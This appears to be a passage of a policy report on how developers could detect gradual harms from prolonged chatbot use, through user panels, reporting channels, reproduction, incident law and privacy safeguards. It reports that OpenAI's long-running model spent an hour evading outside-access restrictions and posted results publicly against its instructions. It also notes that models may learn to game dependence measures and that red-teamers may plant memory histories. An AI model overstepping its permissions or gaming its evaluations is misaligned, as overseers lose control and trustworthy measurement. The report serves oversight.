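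BITE should catch an email from the council rejecting Marta's licence form, but its matching rule would probably miss it. The rule requires the email and the conversation to share more than half of their combined vocabulary. If the email contains 80 different words and the conversation 400, the overlap can't exceed 20%, however closely related they are. BITE also missed conversations on phones. A developer could avoid both problems by asking users in its own app, after two days and again after a month, whether they acted on the answer and whether it was right.

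Outside researchers can collect past conversations right away. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a tool that gives people an analysis of their own use in return for uploading their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Participants needed more than 50 earlier conversations, which excluded anyone who had quickly given up. Mitchell and colleagues want public collections that cover many sessions, with the users' consent, as do Sheahan and Carroll. Such collections would be more useful if they included what happened after each conversation.

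### Searching one person's sessions together

Once the panel has found a failure, developers can check everyone else's logs to see how common it is. Clio, described by Tamkin and colleagues, finds patterns across many accounts, and Anthropic compares the early and late sessions of Claude Code users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study, analyses conversations over time and groups users by when they started, which helps to separate the effects of experience from differences between early and late adopters. None of these is a routine search for failures that develop across one person's chats.

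Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an analyst turn a person's conversations into a series of measurements and look for sudden changes in direction or speed, though this method is untested on chat logs. For example, the share of Marta's messages that mention somebody else's opinion might be 30%, 27% and 25% in the first three weeks and 5% in the fourth. That drop could just mean that she had moved on to designing menus, so a person would have to look at the case before anyone called it a failure.

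Keeping records helps only if someone notices what is in them in time. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then submitted the results to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others working on the same benchmark had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

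Advice that drifts over one person's chats is much harder to spot than a public submission, so a developer should measure how long each failure goes unrecognised and make a named team responsible for shortening that time.

### A reporting channel that reaches a person

Most users will never join a panel, so they need a way to report failures themselves. When Allan Brooks reported a failure, he had ample evidence for an investigation, but he received advice about his settings.

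*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels that developers, security bodies and incident databases run for reporting flaws in AI systems. Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed or which one to use. Only three channels allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Of the four channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three covered only "vulnerabilities", a term from computer security. Someone whose assistant had slowly become too agreeable would have trouble reporting that as a vulnerability.

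The survey led to a shared form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. People can use it to send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases, and can report a flaw whether or not it has hurt anyone. The form draws on *In-house evaluation is not enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders should disclose flaws. Forty-nine experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commented on the design. The researchers haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it can't ensure that companies read the reports they receive.

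California law requires developers of the largest models to publish, with each new model, "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with the developer, but it doesn't require a person to reply. A better channel would send serious reports to someone who can open an investigation, and would tell the sender the outcome.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information, but only about national security and public safety risks. If a company worked out why long chats make its model flatter people, the agreement would not require it to tell the others.

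### Triage and reproduction

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to decide which reports to investigate first, they need to know the model version, the user's location and whether the person used the website or another product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. For a failure after prolonged use, investigators would also need to know whether memory was on, how long the conversation was and when the person began using the model.

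The first questions on the shared form are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intentions could use it. Another is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence, and those reports go to the proper authorities. On day 30, Marta would answer no to all three questions, and a busy team would probably give her report low priority.

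Developers need to group cases like hers. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assessed ten incidents using rules for deciding which ones deserve an international response. Conversations that caused psychological harm reached the threshold only when the researchers assessed them as a group with a shared cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, also recommends linking repeated incidents over time.

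An investigator then tries to reproduce the failure. That requires the transcript, the memory profile, the product's hidden instructions and the model version as they were when the failure occurred. If the bad answer appears in 30% of runs with the saved transcript and memory profile and 10% of runs in an empty session, about 60 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A clear difference suggests an accumulated-context failure. If there is no clear difference but Marta has still stopped ringing her brother, the next step is a randomised trial, because running the model again can't explain a change in her.

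OpenAI's Deployment Simulation already replays real conversations, though it removes the account identifiers needed to link one person's sessions. The old memory profile is harder to obtain because newer memory systems update what they store, so the developer would have to keep dated copies for panel members.

### From a confirmed failure to a test

To turn a confirmed failure into a test, the developer removes the personal details and writes several variations. Each variation needs at least two controls. The first is the same question without the history. The second is a case where the user has supplied sound figures and the encouraging answer is right, so that a model can't pass by discouraging everyone.

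OpenAI built tests like this from the incidents with its long-running model, and recommends that tests match real tasks in length as well as content. Changes in users are harder to turn into tests, but once a trial has shown that a certain kind of reply makes people check less, the developer can test whether later models reply that way.

Mitchell and colleagues would also use long-term measures in training. They propose collecting people's preferences over longer periods, basing rewards or limits on how users change, and adjusting hidden instructions when a conversation crosses a danger threshold. These proposals address a gap, since developers now train mostly on immediate reactions.

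Training on these findings could also make the measures unreliable. A model rewarded for keeping reported dependence low might learn to remind people constantly that the decision is theirs. Users might then report feeling independent while still consulting nobody else. To guard against this, a developer can train on some of the panel's findings, keep others only for testing, and check both against how the next panel behaves. Even tests kept out of training lose value when a developer repeatedly picks whichever model scores best on them, so the panel has to keep finding new failures.

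### What the law requires developers to report

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems must report such incidents to national authorities (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. Under the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, one class of high-risk system providers now also reports directly to the AI Office (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026), with the deadlines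 unchanged.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
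- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. The state must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

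Slow harms mostly fall outside these duties. A hospitalization after weeks of delusional conversation with a chatbot might count as a serious incident under the EU Act, which includes indirect causes, but somebody would have to show that the chatbot contributed. It would not clearly fit any of California's four categories. Growing dependence or a habit of checking AI output less would probably not qualify under either law unless it led to something much worse. California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can avoid triggering it by not looking for failures.

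Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions" because they continue at low severity across many people with no clear beginning or end. They propose that developers agree on categories, monitor each one continuously, and report when its rate rises beyond a set tolerance. Banks already treat fraud losses this way. This suits gradual harms better than incident reports do, but if only a rise triggered a report, a high rate would go unreported as long as it stayed steady. Regulators would therefore also need absolute limits, which Gomez and colleagues allow for.

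### Privacy and consent

Linked conversations reveal more about a user than separate ones. Six months of Marta's chats would show her savings, her doubts about her job and probably her quarrels with her brother, who never agreed to take part. Removing names helps only a little, because the story may still identify her.

Consent therefore has to be narrower and easier to withdraw than a box ticked on joining. BITE keeps browsing history on the user's computer and needs permission each time to share the history from between a conversation and the related email. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", which lets people change their permissions during a study. Ojewale and colleagues let students see and delete anything they had submitted. Such rights leave gaps in the data, and the most sensitive conversations are probably the most likely to disappear. That seems acceptable, provided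 the developer publishes how much is missing.

Technical protections also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds random noise to its data before sending it. The company can estimate totals but can't trust any single answer. If 1,000 phones reported whether a failure had occurred, and each gave the true answer three times in four and the false one otherwise, about 250 would report a failure even if there were none. Two real failures would raise the expected total to only about 251, and chance typically moves the total by about 14. The method could detect the same failure rate among several million phones, but it would never yield a transcript to investigate. Developers would therefore do better to find rare failures through a consenting panel and use noisy data from everyone else to count them.

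### Cost, lawsuits and harm already done

Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant between $40 and $100 for two weeks. At those rates, paying 1,000 people for six months would cost between $520,000 and $1.3 million, not including staff and computing. The higher figure is about 0.26% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California classes a developer as "large". Smaller developers and university groups would find it much harder to pay.

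Legal exposure may deter companies more. A developer that searches for harm creates written evidence that it knew about the harm, and families have already sued OpenAI over long conversations. But the transcripts exist even if the company never studies them, and finding a failure early can mean fewer people are hurt. California exempts critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, but a panel's findings would rarely meet that definition. Lawmakers could protect such findings too, but this might hide evidence from people who were hurt. Gomez and colleagues see a case for mandatory reporting because developers usually see the warning signs first and have the least incentive to report them.

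A panel raises an ethical problem because it learns from harm to its own members, but without one, the same harm reaches far more people. A failure that affects one user in 500 would affect about two people in a panel of 1,000 and 1.6 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The developer could reduce the total harm by giving new models to the panel first. Waiting six weeks before every release may be unrealistic for a company that updated GPT-4o five times in about a year, but the panel could start two weeks early and continue after the release. The panel also needs a rule that staff will step in when a member seems to be in danger, even if that spoils the measurement.

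### What should stay with red-teaming

Red-teamers should keep testing whether a model can be jailbroken or will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Panel members have no reason to attempt this, and a developer can't wait until one of them succeeds. A panel would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, because 1,000 people each having five conversations a day for six months would produce only about 910,000.

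Red-teamers can also take over when the panel finds something new. Once Marta's case is recorded, they can search for the shortest history that makes the model endorse a plan with bad figures, and test whether someone could plant that history in her memory profile.
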